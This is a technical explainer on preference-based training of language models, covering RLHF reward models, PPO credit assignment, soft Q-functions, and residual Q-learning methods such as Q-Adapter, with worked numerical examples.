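# Residual Q-functions and reward models in preference-based training of language models

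## How a reward model trains a language model, and where credit assignment comes in

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by drawing tokens one after another from those probabilities. Training on a large body of text makes its continuations plausible but doesn't make them the ones people would choose, so developers usually add a later stage, preference-based training, in which human judgements about finished answers determine how the model changes.

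The best-known form of this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model gives one score to a whole response. A newer line of work instead uses a residual Q-function, which gives a number to each possible next token and adds it to the output of a frozen base model. Scoring individual tokens would seem to help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which tokens led to the score, but a fair comparison has to start with the parts of standard RLHF that already work at the token level.

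*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the recipe to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and its basic form hasn't changed since. For the task of continuing a passage in a given style, 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train a model whose text people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

### From comparisons to a score

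Training starts from a model that can already do the task to some extent. Developers usually get one by supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on answers that people wrote as demonstrations. They keep a frozen copy of it as a reference, called the base model, π₁. The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for any rule that assigns probabilities to actions.

Next, the model produces several responses to a prompt x, and a labeller picks the best or ranks them. Ziegler and colleagues tried asking for absolute scores instead of comparisons early on, but found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. Comparisons are noisy too. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They ranked between four and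 nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

To get from pairs to a score, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the scalar reward model, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of zero means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting r is then a matter of making the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising

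L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

with y⁺ the response the labeller chose, y⁻ the one the labeller rejected, and E the average over the dataset. A pair that r ranks correctly with a gap of 2 adds 0.13 to this loss. The same pair ranked the wrong way round, again by 2, adds 2.13.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and developers have to choose one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted its scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

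A reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The network outputs such a number at every position in the text, but the loss uses only the one at the end-of-sequence token, the special token that closes a response. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a close reproduction of the summarisation work, reports that the numbers at the other positions are almost always negative and are not valid scores. Reading a standard reward model's output position by position therefore can't show which word lowered the score.

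The reward model's scores are moderately accurate. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of labellers held out of training about 70% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another at a similar rate, so much of the remaining error may come from disagreement among people rather than a fault in the network.

### Maximising the score near the base model

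With r fixed, the language model becomes a policy π that changes during training. The aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₁)

where the average runs over prompts and over responses y that π itself writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₁(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when π and π₁ agree and grows as they part, and β sets its price.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one stock response and keeps its responses similar to those on which the reward model was trained. On responses unlike those, high scores can mean very little. *The N+ Implementation Details* describes two runs with one-billion-parameter models that reached divergences of around 50 and 85 and did well on the objective above, yet a GPT model acting as judge preferred their summaries to the human references less than 20%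 of the time. One of these over-optimised policies ran its words together without spaces. Training included a KL penalty with β = 0.05, so the penalty does not always prevent over-optimisation.

The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of DPO, a way of training on preferences without a separate reward model:

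π∗(y|x) = π₁(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimum reweights the base model's probabilities by the score. Take two responses that are equally likely under π₁ and whose scores differ by 1. At β = 0.5, the higher-scoring one becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. The normalising constant Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write. Evaluating that sum takes far too much computation, so RLHF approaches the optimum by trial and error.

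The trial and error uses a policy-gradient method, most often PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). The current policy writes a batch of responses, and the algorithm raises or lowers the log-probability of each token in proportion to a weight that measures how well that choice turned out. PPO limits these changes. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further out doesn't improve the training objective any more. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that generating responses takes more than 95% of PPO's training time.

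Where does a separate weight for every token come from, when the reward model supplies one number per response?

### One score, many decisions

PPO requires a description of writing as a series of choices, and the token-level Markov decision process provides one. The state is the prompt plus the tokens the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the same text with that token appended, so transitions are deterministic and all the randomness comes from the policy. The episode ends at the end-of-sequence token. The discount factor is 1, so rewards count equally whether they come early or late.

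Write sₜ for the state at step t and aₜ for the token the policy picks there. The reward that PPO actually receives is

before the last token: rₜ = −β log(π(aₜ|sₜ)/π₁(aₜ|sₜ))

at the last token: rₜ = r(x, y) − β log(π(aₜ|sₜ)/π₁(aₜ|sₜ))

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Adding up the rewards therefore gives the score minus β times the log-ratio for the whole response, which on average is exactly the objective above. The KL penalty is spread over the tokens, while the learned score is added only at the end. For one completion plotted in *The N+ Implementation Details*, the score is 4.50 at the end-of-sequence token, and all the other entries are KL terms. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this as the usual arrangement.

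The reward model scores whole responses, but the training updates apply to individual tokens. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call this a contradiction. The reward comes from a bandit problem, in which one choice (here, the entire response) receives one reward and no further choices follow, but the optimisation treats each token as a choice that affects what comes after it.

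Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each token contributed to the score for the whole response. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the policy writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The response gets a low score, but the score doesn't identify which token is wrong. Counting each word and the full stop as one token, six of the seven tokens are fine and only "Sydney" is wrong. Good credit assignment would lower the probability of "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is" and leave the probabilities of the other six tokens unchanged.

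### Values, advantages and the critic

Reinforcement learning has standard quantities for this. The value V(s) is the total future reward to expect, on average, when the policy continues from state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the same average given that the next token is a. Their difference is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the token did better than the policy's average choice in that spot.

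In the Australian example, we ignore the KL terms and give a sentence a score of 1 if it ends in "Canberra" and 0 if it ends in "Sydney". We also assume that the policy has a 70% chance of finishing with the right city, however the sentence opens. Then V is 0.7 at the start and stays at 0.7 through "The capital of Australia is". Q is then 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney", so their advantages are +0.3 and −0.7. Every other token has an advantage of zero because it did not change the expected score. For the response ending in "Sydney", the initial 0.7 plus all the advantages equals 0, the score it received. This sum always equals the score when the next state is certain, so the advantages fully account for where a response gained or lost.

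The true V is unknown, so PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate it from partial responses. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists four networks in the standard set-up: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the frozen reference. The reward model scores complete responses, while the critic predicts at each token how much reward is still to come and is trained to match the reward actually received. *The N+ Implementation Details* describes the trained critic as in effect a per-token reward model, though in that project, as in Stiennon and colleagues', the critic was initialized as a copy of the ordinary reward model.

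From the critic's estimates PPO computes, at each token, a temporal-difference error:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

δₜ is the reward at that step plus the change in expected future reward. With an exact critic and deterministic transitions, it equals the advantage. When the critic is imperfect, its mistakes carry over into δₜ, so PPO adds the δ terms from later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor λ per step: δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ and so on. This is called generalised advantage estimation. At λ = 0, PPO relies entirely on the critic to estimate future reward. At λ = 1, the critic supplies only a baseline, and the weight on a token is the reward that followed minus the reward expected beforehand. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and *The N+ Implementation Details* both use λ = 0.95.

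For the single response that ended in "Sydney", and with an exact critic, the weights work out as follows.

| Token | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| capital | 0 | −0.57 | −0.70 |
| of | 0 | −0.60 | −0.70 |
| Australia | 0 | −0.63 | −0.70 |
| is | 0 | −0.67 | −0.70 |
| Sydney | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with a perfect critic, then, the usual setting also gives the words before "Sydney" most of the blame for it, though they were not at fault. Over many samples this cancels, since the 70% of responses that end in "Canberra" give the same early words a smaller push upwards, and 0.7 × 0.3 equals 0.3 × 0.7. But it adds noise, which takes more samples to average out. The full stop gets no blame, because the critic's estimate has already fallen by then.

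GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shen and colleagues treat as the turning point for training on reasoning tasks, has no critic. It scores a group of responses to the same prompt, compares each score with the group's average, and gives every token in a response the same weight, so the full stop after "Sydney" would get as much blame as "Sydney" itself. GRPO is attractive because a critic has to be about as large as the policy, which roughly doubles memory and compute according to the survey, and can become unstable when rewards are sparse. The critic in the standard pipeline is thus already a mechanism for credit assignment, however well or badly it works in practice.

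### The soft versions of Q and V

The critic estimates the value of the current policy. Residual Q-functions are instead based on the soft Q-function and the soft value, which describe the best policy for an objective that also rewards randomness.

The KL penalty already contains such a payment. Split the term at each token into two parts, −β log π(a|s) and +β log π₁(a|s). Averaged over the policy's own choices, −log π(a|s) is the entropy of the policy at that state, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Penalising departure from π₁ is therefore the same as adding β log π₁(a|s) to the reward and paying an entropy bonus with weight β. This is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, and *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) gives its solution for control problems. In the token-level form that Rafailov and colleagues use in *From r to Q*, the soft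 Q-function satisfies

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π₁(a|s) + V∗(s′)

where s′ is the state after token a, V∗ is zero once the response has ended, and r(s, a) is zero in the standard pipeline except at the last token. Two further equations tie Q∗ to the best policy π∗ and to V∗:

π∗(a|s) = exp((Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s))/β)

V∗(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q∗(s, a)/β)

The policy is a softmax of Q∗. Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. The value V∗ is a log-sum-exp of Q∗, which acts as a smoothed maximum. As β shrinks towards zero, V∗ approaches the largest Q∗ among the available tokens.

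At a given state s, the best policy maximises the average of Q∗(s, a) − β log π(a|s) over the tokens it samples. Setting the derivative for each token to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, shows that Q∗(s, a) − β log π(a|s) is the same for every token. Its average is V∗(s), so it equals V∗(s) for every token, and rearranging gives the softmax. Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 gives the log-sum-exp.

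In the earlier example, "The capital of Australia is", if the base model gives 0.7 to "Canberra" and 0.3 to "Sydney", the scores are still 1 and 0, and β is 0.5, then Q∗ is 0.82 for "Canberra" and −0.60 for "Sydney", and V∗ is 0.85. The best policy writes "Canberra" 94.5% of the time, and reweighting whole responses by exp(r/β) gives the same figure. The soft advantages, Q∗ minus V∗, are −0.03 and −1.45. Under this definition they can never be positive, because each equals β times the logarithm of a probability, so the gap between them is what distinguishes the good token from the bad one.

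A language model also ends with a softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs, called logits, into token probabilities. Adding an amount to a token's Q∗ therefore changes the policy in the same way as adding that amount, divided by β, to the token's logit. This lets a residual Q-function adjust the logits as the model generates text.

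## What a residual Q-function is

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Q-Adapter* that laboratories have almost never released the reward functions used to train their open language models, even though they release the weights. Developers therefore usually can't train a model on the sum of its old reward and a new one, which would be the natural way to add a preference, say for a particular professional style, without losing what the model already does well.

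The same problem had already come up in robot and vehicle control. In *Residual Q-Learning*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2023) considered policies that had learned by imitating demonstrations and whose reward had never been written down. They called the task policy customisation. Estimating the reward behind the demonstrations first (inverse reinforcement learning) usually means fitting a reward and a policy together, which can work poorly. Their method leaves the old reward unknown and learns only how much the new reward changes the value of each action.

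Call the old reward r₁ and the new one r₂. Both are rewards for single tokens, r(s, a), as before. If the base model itself came out of RLHF, r₁ also contains the log-probabilities of the older model that served as its reference. The customised policy should maximise

λr₁ + r₂, plus an entropy bonus with weight β

where λ sets how much the old reward counts (it has nothing to do with the λ of generalised advantage estimation). The derivation needs one premise, which is that the base model π₁ is already the best policy for r₁ with an entropy bonus of some weight α₁. Its soft Q-function and soft value then satisfy

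Q₁(s, a) = r₁(s, a) + γV₁(s′)

V₁(s) = α₁ log Σₐ exp(Q₁(s, a)/α₁)

π₁(a|s) = exp((Q₁(s, a) − V₁(s))/α₁)

Here γ is the discount factor, still 1 for text. In control the next state can be random, and an average over next states then goes in front of V₁(s′). The customised policy π̃ obeys the same equations with λr₁ + r₂ as the reward and β as the weight. Write Q̃ and Ṽ for its soft Q-function and soft value. The residual Q-function is the difference

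Q̂(s, a) = Q̃(s, a) − λQ₁(s, a)

The residual Q-function measures how much a token's value changes when r₂ is added to the old reward. The developer can't compute either term on the right, because both depend on r₁, but can still compute their difference.

### Where the unknown value cancels

Start with the policy. The customised policy is a softmax, so π̃(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q̃(s, a)/β), and by definition Q̃ = λQ₁ + Q̂. Taking the logarithm of the base policy gives

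Q₁(s, a) = α₁ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s)

Anyone who holds the weights can read off the first term. The second, V₁(s), depends on r₁, so nobody outside the original laboratory can work it out. Putting the two together,

π̃(a|s) ∝ exp((λα₁ log π₁(a|s) + λV₁(s) + Q̂(s, a))/β)

But V₁(s) depends only on the text so far. It multiplies the weight of every candidate token by the same factor, and that factor drops out when the weights are normalised to sum to 1. With α₀ = λα₁, what remains is

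π̃(a|s) ∝ exp((α₀ log π₁(a|s) + Q̂(s, a))/β)

So the customised model takes the frozen model's log-probabilities, scales them, adds Q̂ and applies a softmax.

It still has to be possible to find Q̂ without r₁. Substituting the Bellman equations for Q̃ and Q₁ into the definition,

Q̂(s, a) = λr₁(s, a) + r₂(s, a) + γṼ(s′) − λ(r₁(s, a) + γV₁(s′))

= r₂(s, a) + γ(Ṽ(s′) − λV₁(s′))

The old reward has gone, because both Q-functions count it for the same token in the same state. Two unknown values are left, both at the next state. Now write out Ṽ(s′), using Q̃ = α₀ log π₁ + λV₁ + Q̂ again:

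Ṽ(s′) = β log Σₐ′ exp((α₀ log π₁(a′|s′) + Q̂(s′, a′) + λV₁(s′))/β)

Adding the same amount to every entry of a log-sum-exp adds that amount to the result. λV₁(s′) therefore comes out in front of the logarithm, and the subtraction in the line above removes it. This is the second and last place where the unknown value cancels. The remainder is the residual value V̂:

V̂(s) = β log Σₐ exp((α₀ log π₁(a|s) + Q̂(s, a))/β)

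Q̂(s, a) = r₂(s, a) + γV̂(s′)

with V̂ equal to zero once the response has ended. Everything on the right is now available: the new reward, the frozen model's log-probabilities and Q̂ itself at the next step. One can start from any guess for Q̂ and apply the update repeatedly until it settles. For short responses, a single pass backwards from the last token gives the exact answer.

The entropy weight α₁ of the base model is also unknown, but it appears only in the product λα₁. Li, Tang and colleagues therefore tune the product as a single setting, α₀, so a developer who chooses α₀ does not know λ. For example, α₀ = 0.1 gives the old reward its full weight (λ = 1) if α₁ was 0.1, but ten times that weight (λ = 10) if α₁ was 0.01.

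The ratio α₀/β also has its own effect because it is an exponent on the base model's probabilities. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and Q̂ is the same for both. The probabilities do not change if α₀ = β, but they become 0.84 and 0.16 if α₀ = 2β.

### A two-token example

Let every response consist of two tokens, a or b followed by c or d. The base model gives each option probability 0.5 at both steps, and α₀ = β = γ = 1. The new reward r₂ is 2 for the response "ac" and 0 for the other three.

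The calculation runs backwards. At the second token nothing follows, so Q̂ is just the score: 2 for c after a, and 0 in the other cases. The residual value after a is

V̂(a) = log(0.5e² + 0.5e⁰) = log 4.195 = 1.434

and after b it is log(0.5 + 0.5) = 0. There is no reward at the first token itself, so these values are also the Q̂ of choosing a and b. At the start,

V̂(start) = log(0.5 × 4.195 + 0.5) = log 2.597 = 0.954

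The new probability of each token is its weight, π₁ exp(Q̂), divided by the sum of the weights in that state.

| Text so far | Next token | Base probability | Q̂ | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | a | 0.5 | 1.434 | 2.097 | 0.807 |
| (start) | b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.193 |
| a | c | 0.5 | 2 | 3.695 | 0.881 |
| a | d | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.119 |
| b | c | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
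| b | d | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The customised model writes "ac" with probability 0.807 × 0.881 = 0.711. Reweighting whole responses should give the same figure. Each response has probability 0.25 under the base model, so "ac" has weight 0.25e² = 1.847 and the other three have 0.25 each. The weights total 2.597, and 1.847/2.597 = 0.711. This total is the normalising constant Z(x) from the whole-response formula, and its logarithm is V̂ at the start.

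The calculation above does not use r₁, and trying two different choices of r₁ shows that it cancels. Let λ = α₁ = 1. If r₁ is zero everywhere, the base model is optimal, since no token is then better than another. V₁ after a is log 2 = 0.693, Ṽ after a is log(e² + 1) = 2.127, and the difference is 1.434. Now suppose r₁ is −5 for choosing a and +5 for whichever token comes next. The base model is still optimal, because the two amounts cancel over the response. V₁ after a rises to 5.693 and Ṽ to 7.127, and the difference is again 1.434.

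Q̂ depends on what the base model is likely to write next as well as on the new reward. If the base model in the example instead picked c only 1% of the time after a, Q̂ for a would fall to log(0.01e² + 0.99) = 0.062, and the customised model would choose a 52% of the time. The soft Q-function for r₂ alone, which leaves out the base model, gives 2.127 for a and 0.693 for b. With those values in place of Q̂, the model would choose a 81% of the time, even though it would then go on to c, and so earn the reward, in only about 7% of those cases.

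### Is the base model optimal for anything?

Li, Zhang and colleagues take the premise to mean that RLHF produced the base model. They list this as a limitation, since many open models have had only supervised fine-tuning. Their experiments start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and they count it as meeting the condition. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, but no real training run reaches it exactly, so the premise holds only approximately even for this model.

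Read literally, though, the mathematics asks for much less than RLHF. Take any policy that gives every token a positive probability, as every softmax does, pick any α₁ above zero, and let

r₁(s, a) = α₁ log π₁(a|s)

If V₁ is zero in every state, Q₁ equals α₁ log π₁. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the log-sum-exp is α₁ log 1 = 0, which matches V₁, and the softmax of Q₁ gives back π₁. All the equations hold, so any softmax policy is optimal for some reward, whether it came from RLHF, supervised fine-tuning or random initial weights. Other choices of V₁ give other rewards with the same optimal policy, like the 5-point one above.

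We can reach the same conclusion without r₁ by adding α₀ log π₁(a|s) to both sides of the Bellman equation for Q̂. This gives an ordinary soft Q-function for the reward r₂ + α₀ log π₁, which makes sense for any base model. When α₀ = β, this is the reward in KL-penalised training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use this form in *Residual Policy Gradient* to extend residual Q-learning to policy-gradient methods such as PPO. They say that the prior policy need not be optimal in practice, and they treat α₀ and β as two free settings.

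The customised policy is therefore well defined, but that doesn't show that r₁ is worth keeping. A reward equal to α₁ log π₁ is higher for tokens that the base model was already more likely to write. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" 90% and "Canberra" 10% after "The capital of Australia is". With α₁ = 1, this reward is −0.11 for "Sydney" and −2.30 for "Canberra", so preserving it preserves the model's mistake. In the earlier two-token example, the base model was optimal even with a reward of zero, so there were no preferences to preserve.

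Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that a customised model should keep maximising r₁ because r₁ represents general human values, and that doing so protects the model's existing abilities. This holds only if the reward for which the model is actually optimal is close to the one its developers intended. Whether it is close has to be tested for each model, since a proof that the model is optimal for some reward doesn't show that the reward is the intended one.

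A second difficulty is that, even with a good base model, the customised policy will reach states that the base model rarely visited, and log π₁ has to be a good guide in those states too. Li, Tang and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method. They suggest putting obvious parts of the old task, such as not crashing, into r₂ where possible.

### Residual Q-learning in control

Experiments by Li, Tang and colleagues show how much the quality of the base policy matters. They chose four simulated tasks for which they knew r₁. The algorithm never used r₁, but knowing it let them measure how much of the base policy's performance on r₁ the customised policy kept. For each task they trained one base policy by reinforcement learning and a second by imitating the first, then added a requirement. They learned Q̂ alone for tasks with a short list of possible actions. For tasks with continuous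 actions, they trained a policy network alongside Q̂, using a residual version of the soft actor-critic algorithm. The results are averages over 4,000 episodes.

| Task | Added requirement | Measure | Base policy from reinforcement learning | Base policy from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Keep the cart central | Mean distance from centre | 0.15 → 0.05 | 0.19 → 0.07 |
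| Driving up a mountain | Avoid negative actions | Negative actions per episode | 42.3 → 37.9 | 64.4 → 41.1 |
| Highway driving | Keep to the right | Lane index (1 is rightmost) | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.50 → 0.99 |
| Parking | Stay inside the slot's lines | Episodes without a violation | 57.6% → 96.1% | 11.3% → 66.1% |

The policies from reinforcement learning did almost as well on the original task after customisation. Their success rate stayed at 97.2% on the highway and fell from 99.1% to 98.7% in parking. The original highway reward fell from 44.7 to 42.2, but a policy trained directly on the sum of both rewards got 42.0, so the fall seems to come from keeping right rather than from a fault in the method. On the mountain task, customisation cut negative actions only to 37.9, while the policy trained on the full reward cut them to 27.9. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to approximation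 errors in the networks.

The imitation policy for parking, π₁, succeeded only 70.9% of the time. Customisation raised this to 83.6%, perhaps because the rule about the lines also guided the car into the slot. That is still 15 points below the policy customised from the better base, so in practice the weakness of π₁ carried over to the customised policy.

They also tried a shortcut, replacing Q̂ with the soft Q-function for r₂ alone. In parking, the hardest of the tasks, this did much worse. The policy parked successfully less often and still crossed the lines more often. A third variant, which added a KL penalty to the reward and trained with soft actor-critic, failed to learn the basic task. They read this as evidence against penalising divergence, but soft actor-critic also failed on the augmented reward r₂ + α₀ log π₁, which they show is theoretically equivalent to their own method. The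 failure is therefore stronger evidence that the objective was hard to optimise in that form than that the objective itself was flawed.

These algorithms can need a lot of training in the environment. A follow-up, *Residual-MPPI* (2024), customises a policy by planning while the policy runs. It used 2,000 steps of data to learn how the environment behaves, and in three simulated robot tasks it obtained total rewards comparable to those of residual soft actor-critic after 4 million steps.

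All of this assumes that someone can write r₂ down. *MEReQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) instead infers the new reward from human interventions. A person watches the policy, takes over when it does something they dislike, and hands control back when satisfied. The method assumes that the person's reward is r₁ plus a weighted sum of known features, such as which lane the car is in. It adjusts the weights until the features of the policy's behaviour match those recorded while the person was in control. Because r₁ doesn't depend on these weights, it drops out of the gradient. A residual Q-learning step then updates the policy, and the cycle repeats until the person rarely needs to step in.

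In simulated highway driving with an artificial expert, MEReQ needed about 2,250 expert steps to bring interventions below 5% of the time. Inferring the expert's whole reward instead of the difference took about 4,330 steps from the same starting policy. With a real person, the two approaches took 654 and 1,270 steps on the highway, and 423 and 564 for a robot arm pushing a wine bottle near its base. There were only three human trials per method, so the bottle result in particular is weak evidence. The tasks also suited MEReQ, since the expert's reward in the simulated versions differed from the old one by a single term. Still, the results support the practical reason for using residuals, which is that the difference can take less data to learn than the whole reward when the policy already contains most of what a person wants. *Q-Adapter* applies the same idea to language models, using comparisons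 between responses in place of interventions.

### Two other meanings of "residual"

In reinforcement learning, "residual" more often refers to an error. The Bellman residual is the gap between the two sides of a Bellman equation for an estimated Q-function, and the goal of training is to reduce it to zero. In the two-token example, if a network estimated Q̂ for a as 1 and its values after a were exact, its Bellman residual would be 0.434. The correct estimate, 1.434, has a Bellman residual of zero. A residual Q-function can therefore have large values, if the new reward requires them, and still have a Bellman residual of zero.

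In robotics, a residual policy is a policy that corrects the action of another policy, called the base policy. If the base policy proposes moving the arm 3 centimetres and the residual policy adds half a centimetre, the robot moves it 3.5. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025) trains a residual policy on top of a frozen base policy, and trains its Q-function by minimising the mean squared Bellman error, so the work involves both meanings of "residual", a correction and a Bellman error. Tokens are discrete, so a token such as "Sydney" can't be shifted by a small amount the way an arm movement can. A residual Q-function instead corrects the scores of the tokens before the model draws one.

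## Learning the residual Q-function directly from preferences

The update rule for Q̂ requires a known reward r₂ for each token. When people supply only comparisons between responses, both r₁ and r₂ are unknown. One option is to fit r₂ to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss and then solve for Q̂. Li, Zhang and colleagues instead train Q̂ directly on the comparisons, without fitting a reward model.

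### Turning the Bellman equation around

Solving the Bellman equation for the reward instead of for Q̂ gives

r₂(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − γV̂(s′)

This is the inverse Bellman step. V̂ depends only on Q̂ and the frozen model's log-probabilities, so the reward that a given Q̂ implies can be computed from those two. For a fixed base model, β, α₀ and γ, the correspondence between r₂ and Q̂ is one-to-one. In the earlier two-token example, Q̂ for a and V̂ after a were both 1.434, so the implied reward for a is 0. For c after a it is 2 − 0 = 2, so the total for "ac" is 2, as it should be.

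Even a wrong Q̂ implies a reward. For example, with the same base model, which gives every option probability 0.5, an untrained network might set Q̂ to 1 for a and to 0 for everything else. V̂ is 0 after either first token, so the implied reward is 1 for choosing a and 0 for every other choice. "ac" and "ad" therefore both have a total reward of 1. If labellers always prefer "ac" to "ad", this network gives their choice a probability of only 50%, so training should raise Q̂ for c after a or lower it for d.

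Suppose training raises the value of c to 1. The gap between the two responses is then 1, so the predicted preference rises to 73%. But V̂ after a also rises, from 0 to 0.620, so the implied reward for a falls from 1 to 0.380. Changing one token's value therefore changes the implied reward of the token before it, which doesn't happen with an ordinary reward model.

Comparisons don't determine r₂ or Q̂, even though the two correspond exactly. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two totals, so many ways of dividing a total among the tokens fit the labels equally well.

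### Inverse Preference Learning

The idea of replacing the reward with an expression in Q came from robotics. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) trains a Q-function on a fixed dataset of preferences, without a reward network. It uses the inverse of the soft Bellman equation to convert Q-values into rewards under a given policy, and requires those rewards to agree with the preferences. Training also pushes the Q-function towards the optimal Q-function for the rewards it currently implies.

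On robotics benchmarks, the method was competitive with preference-based methods that used two to ten times as many parameters. However, Hejna and Sadigh found that learning was sometimes less stable than it would be with a fixed reward, because the implied reward and the policy both change during training. They left language models to future work.

Li, Zhang and colleagues say this work inspired their derivation. Their version adds the frozen base model through V̂ and learns only the residual. Because a text model's vocabulary is finite, a program can compute V̂ exactly by summing over every token. The best policy then follows from Q̂ by a softmax, so Q-Adapter needs no separate steps to improve a policy. The implied reward still changes during training, as in the example above.

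### The loss and the algorithm

Let Q_θ be a neural network with trainable weights θ that approximates Q̂, and write r₂(s, a; θ) for the reward it implies. Let R⁺ be the sum of these rewards over the tokens of the preferred response, and R⁻ the sum over the rejected one. The Q-Adapter loss is

L(θ) = E[−log σ(R⁺ − R⁻) + η Σ r₂(s, a; θ)²]

where the last sum runs over every token of both responses. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with implied rewards in place of a reward model's scores. The second is an L2 penalty, so called because it squares each reward, and η sets its weight.

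Training and use then go as follows.

1. Start with the preference pairs, the frozen model π₁, the settings α₀, β, γ and η, and some initial weights θ.
2. Draw a batch of pairs, 512 in the experiments.
3. At each position in both responses, compute log π₁ and Q_θ for every token in the vocabulary, and combine them into V̂.
4. For the token that actually appears at each position, subtract γV̂ at the next state from Q_θ. Add up the results for each response.
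5. Adjust θ to lower the loss, leaving π₁ unchanged, and return to step 2.
6. When training ends, put Q_θ in place of Q̂ in the formula for the customised policy and draw tokens from that policy.

The model never writes a response during training. For PPO, by contrast, generation takes up most of the training time.

The L2 penalty keeps the implied rewards from drifting to very large values. The Bradley-Terry loss does not prevent this drift, because it does not change when both scores in a pair shift by the same amount. Widening the gap between the scores of a consistently labeled pair also always lowers the loss a little more, however large the gap already is.

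For example, suppose people always prefer "The capital of Australia is Canberra." to "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The rewards for the first five words are the same in both sentences, so they cancel out of the gap, and the penalty pushes them to zero. The gap comes from the city and the full stop after it. If training can set each token's reward freely and η is 0.1, the lowest loss gives +0.53 to "Canberra" and to its full stop, and −0.53 to "Sydney" and to its full stop. The gap is then 2.13, which gives a predicted preference of 89% for the first sentence, whereas without the penalty the gap would keep growing indefinitely.

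The full stop gets as much reward as the city because squaring penalizes one large reward more than two small ones. The city's value still reaches the policy because Q̂ also includes later rewards. If γ is 1 and the base model is certain to write the full stop, Q̂ for "Canberra" is 0.53 + 0.53 = 1.06.

The formula also restrains the scores of short responses much more than those of long ones. At η = 0.1, a gap of 4 spread evenly over 4 tokens gives a penalty of 0.4, while the same gap spread over 400 tokens gives a penalty of 0.004.

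In the first preprint, Li, Zhang and colleagues print the formula with the sign of the penalty reversed, which would favour ever larger rewards, although their code adds the penalty correctly. The code also divides the gap by the padded length of the sequences and averages the penalty over tokens, so η = 0.1 does not give the same penalty strength as in the formula. If the variable names are right, the code also marks the rejected response as the preferred one. The trained models did learn the new preferences, so the most likely explanation is a mix-up in the names or the order of the batch.

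### The adapter

Q_θ has to output a number for every token in the vocabulary, as a language model does. Li, Zhang and colleagues build it from the base model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that freezes a weight matrix and adds a correction made from two much thinner trainable matrices. At rank 8, the setting in the later version of their paper, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million frozen weights, and its correction has 65,536 trainable ones. The whole adapter adds about 3 million trainable parameters to a base model with 8 billion.

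The network outputs Q_θ with LoRA switched on and reverts to the base model, which gives log π₁, with LoRA switched off. One copy of the large network can therefore compute both, but it has to run twice for every token, in training and in use.

The second run also takes memory. A language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens (the key-value cache) to avoid recomputing them. The LoRA corrections change those results, so Q-Adapter keeps two caches. Li, Zhang and colleagues call the resulting inference overhead moderate and similar to other methods. But a developer can merge an ordinary LoRA fine-tune into the base weights and run the model once per token. Merging the weights doesn't reproduce Q-Adapter, because it combines the outputs of two runs.

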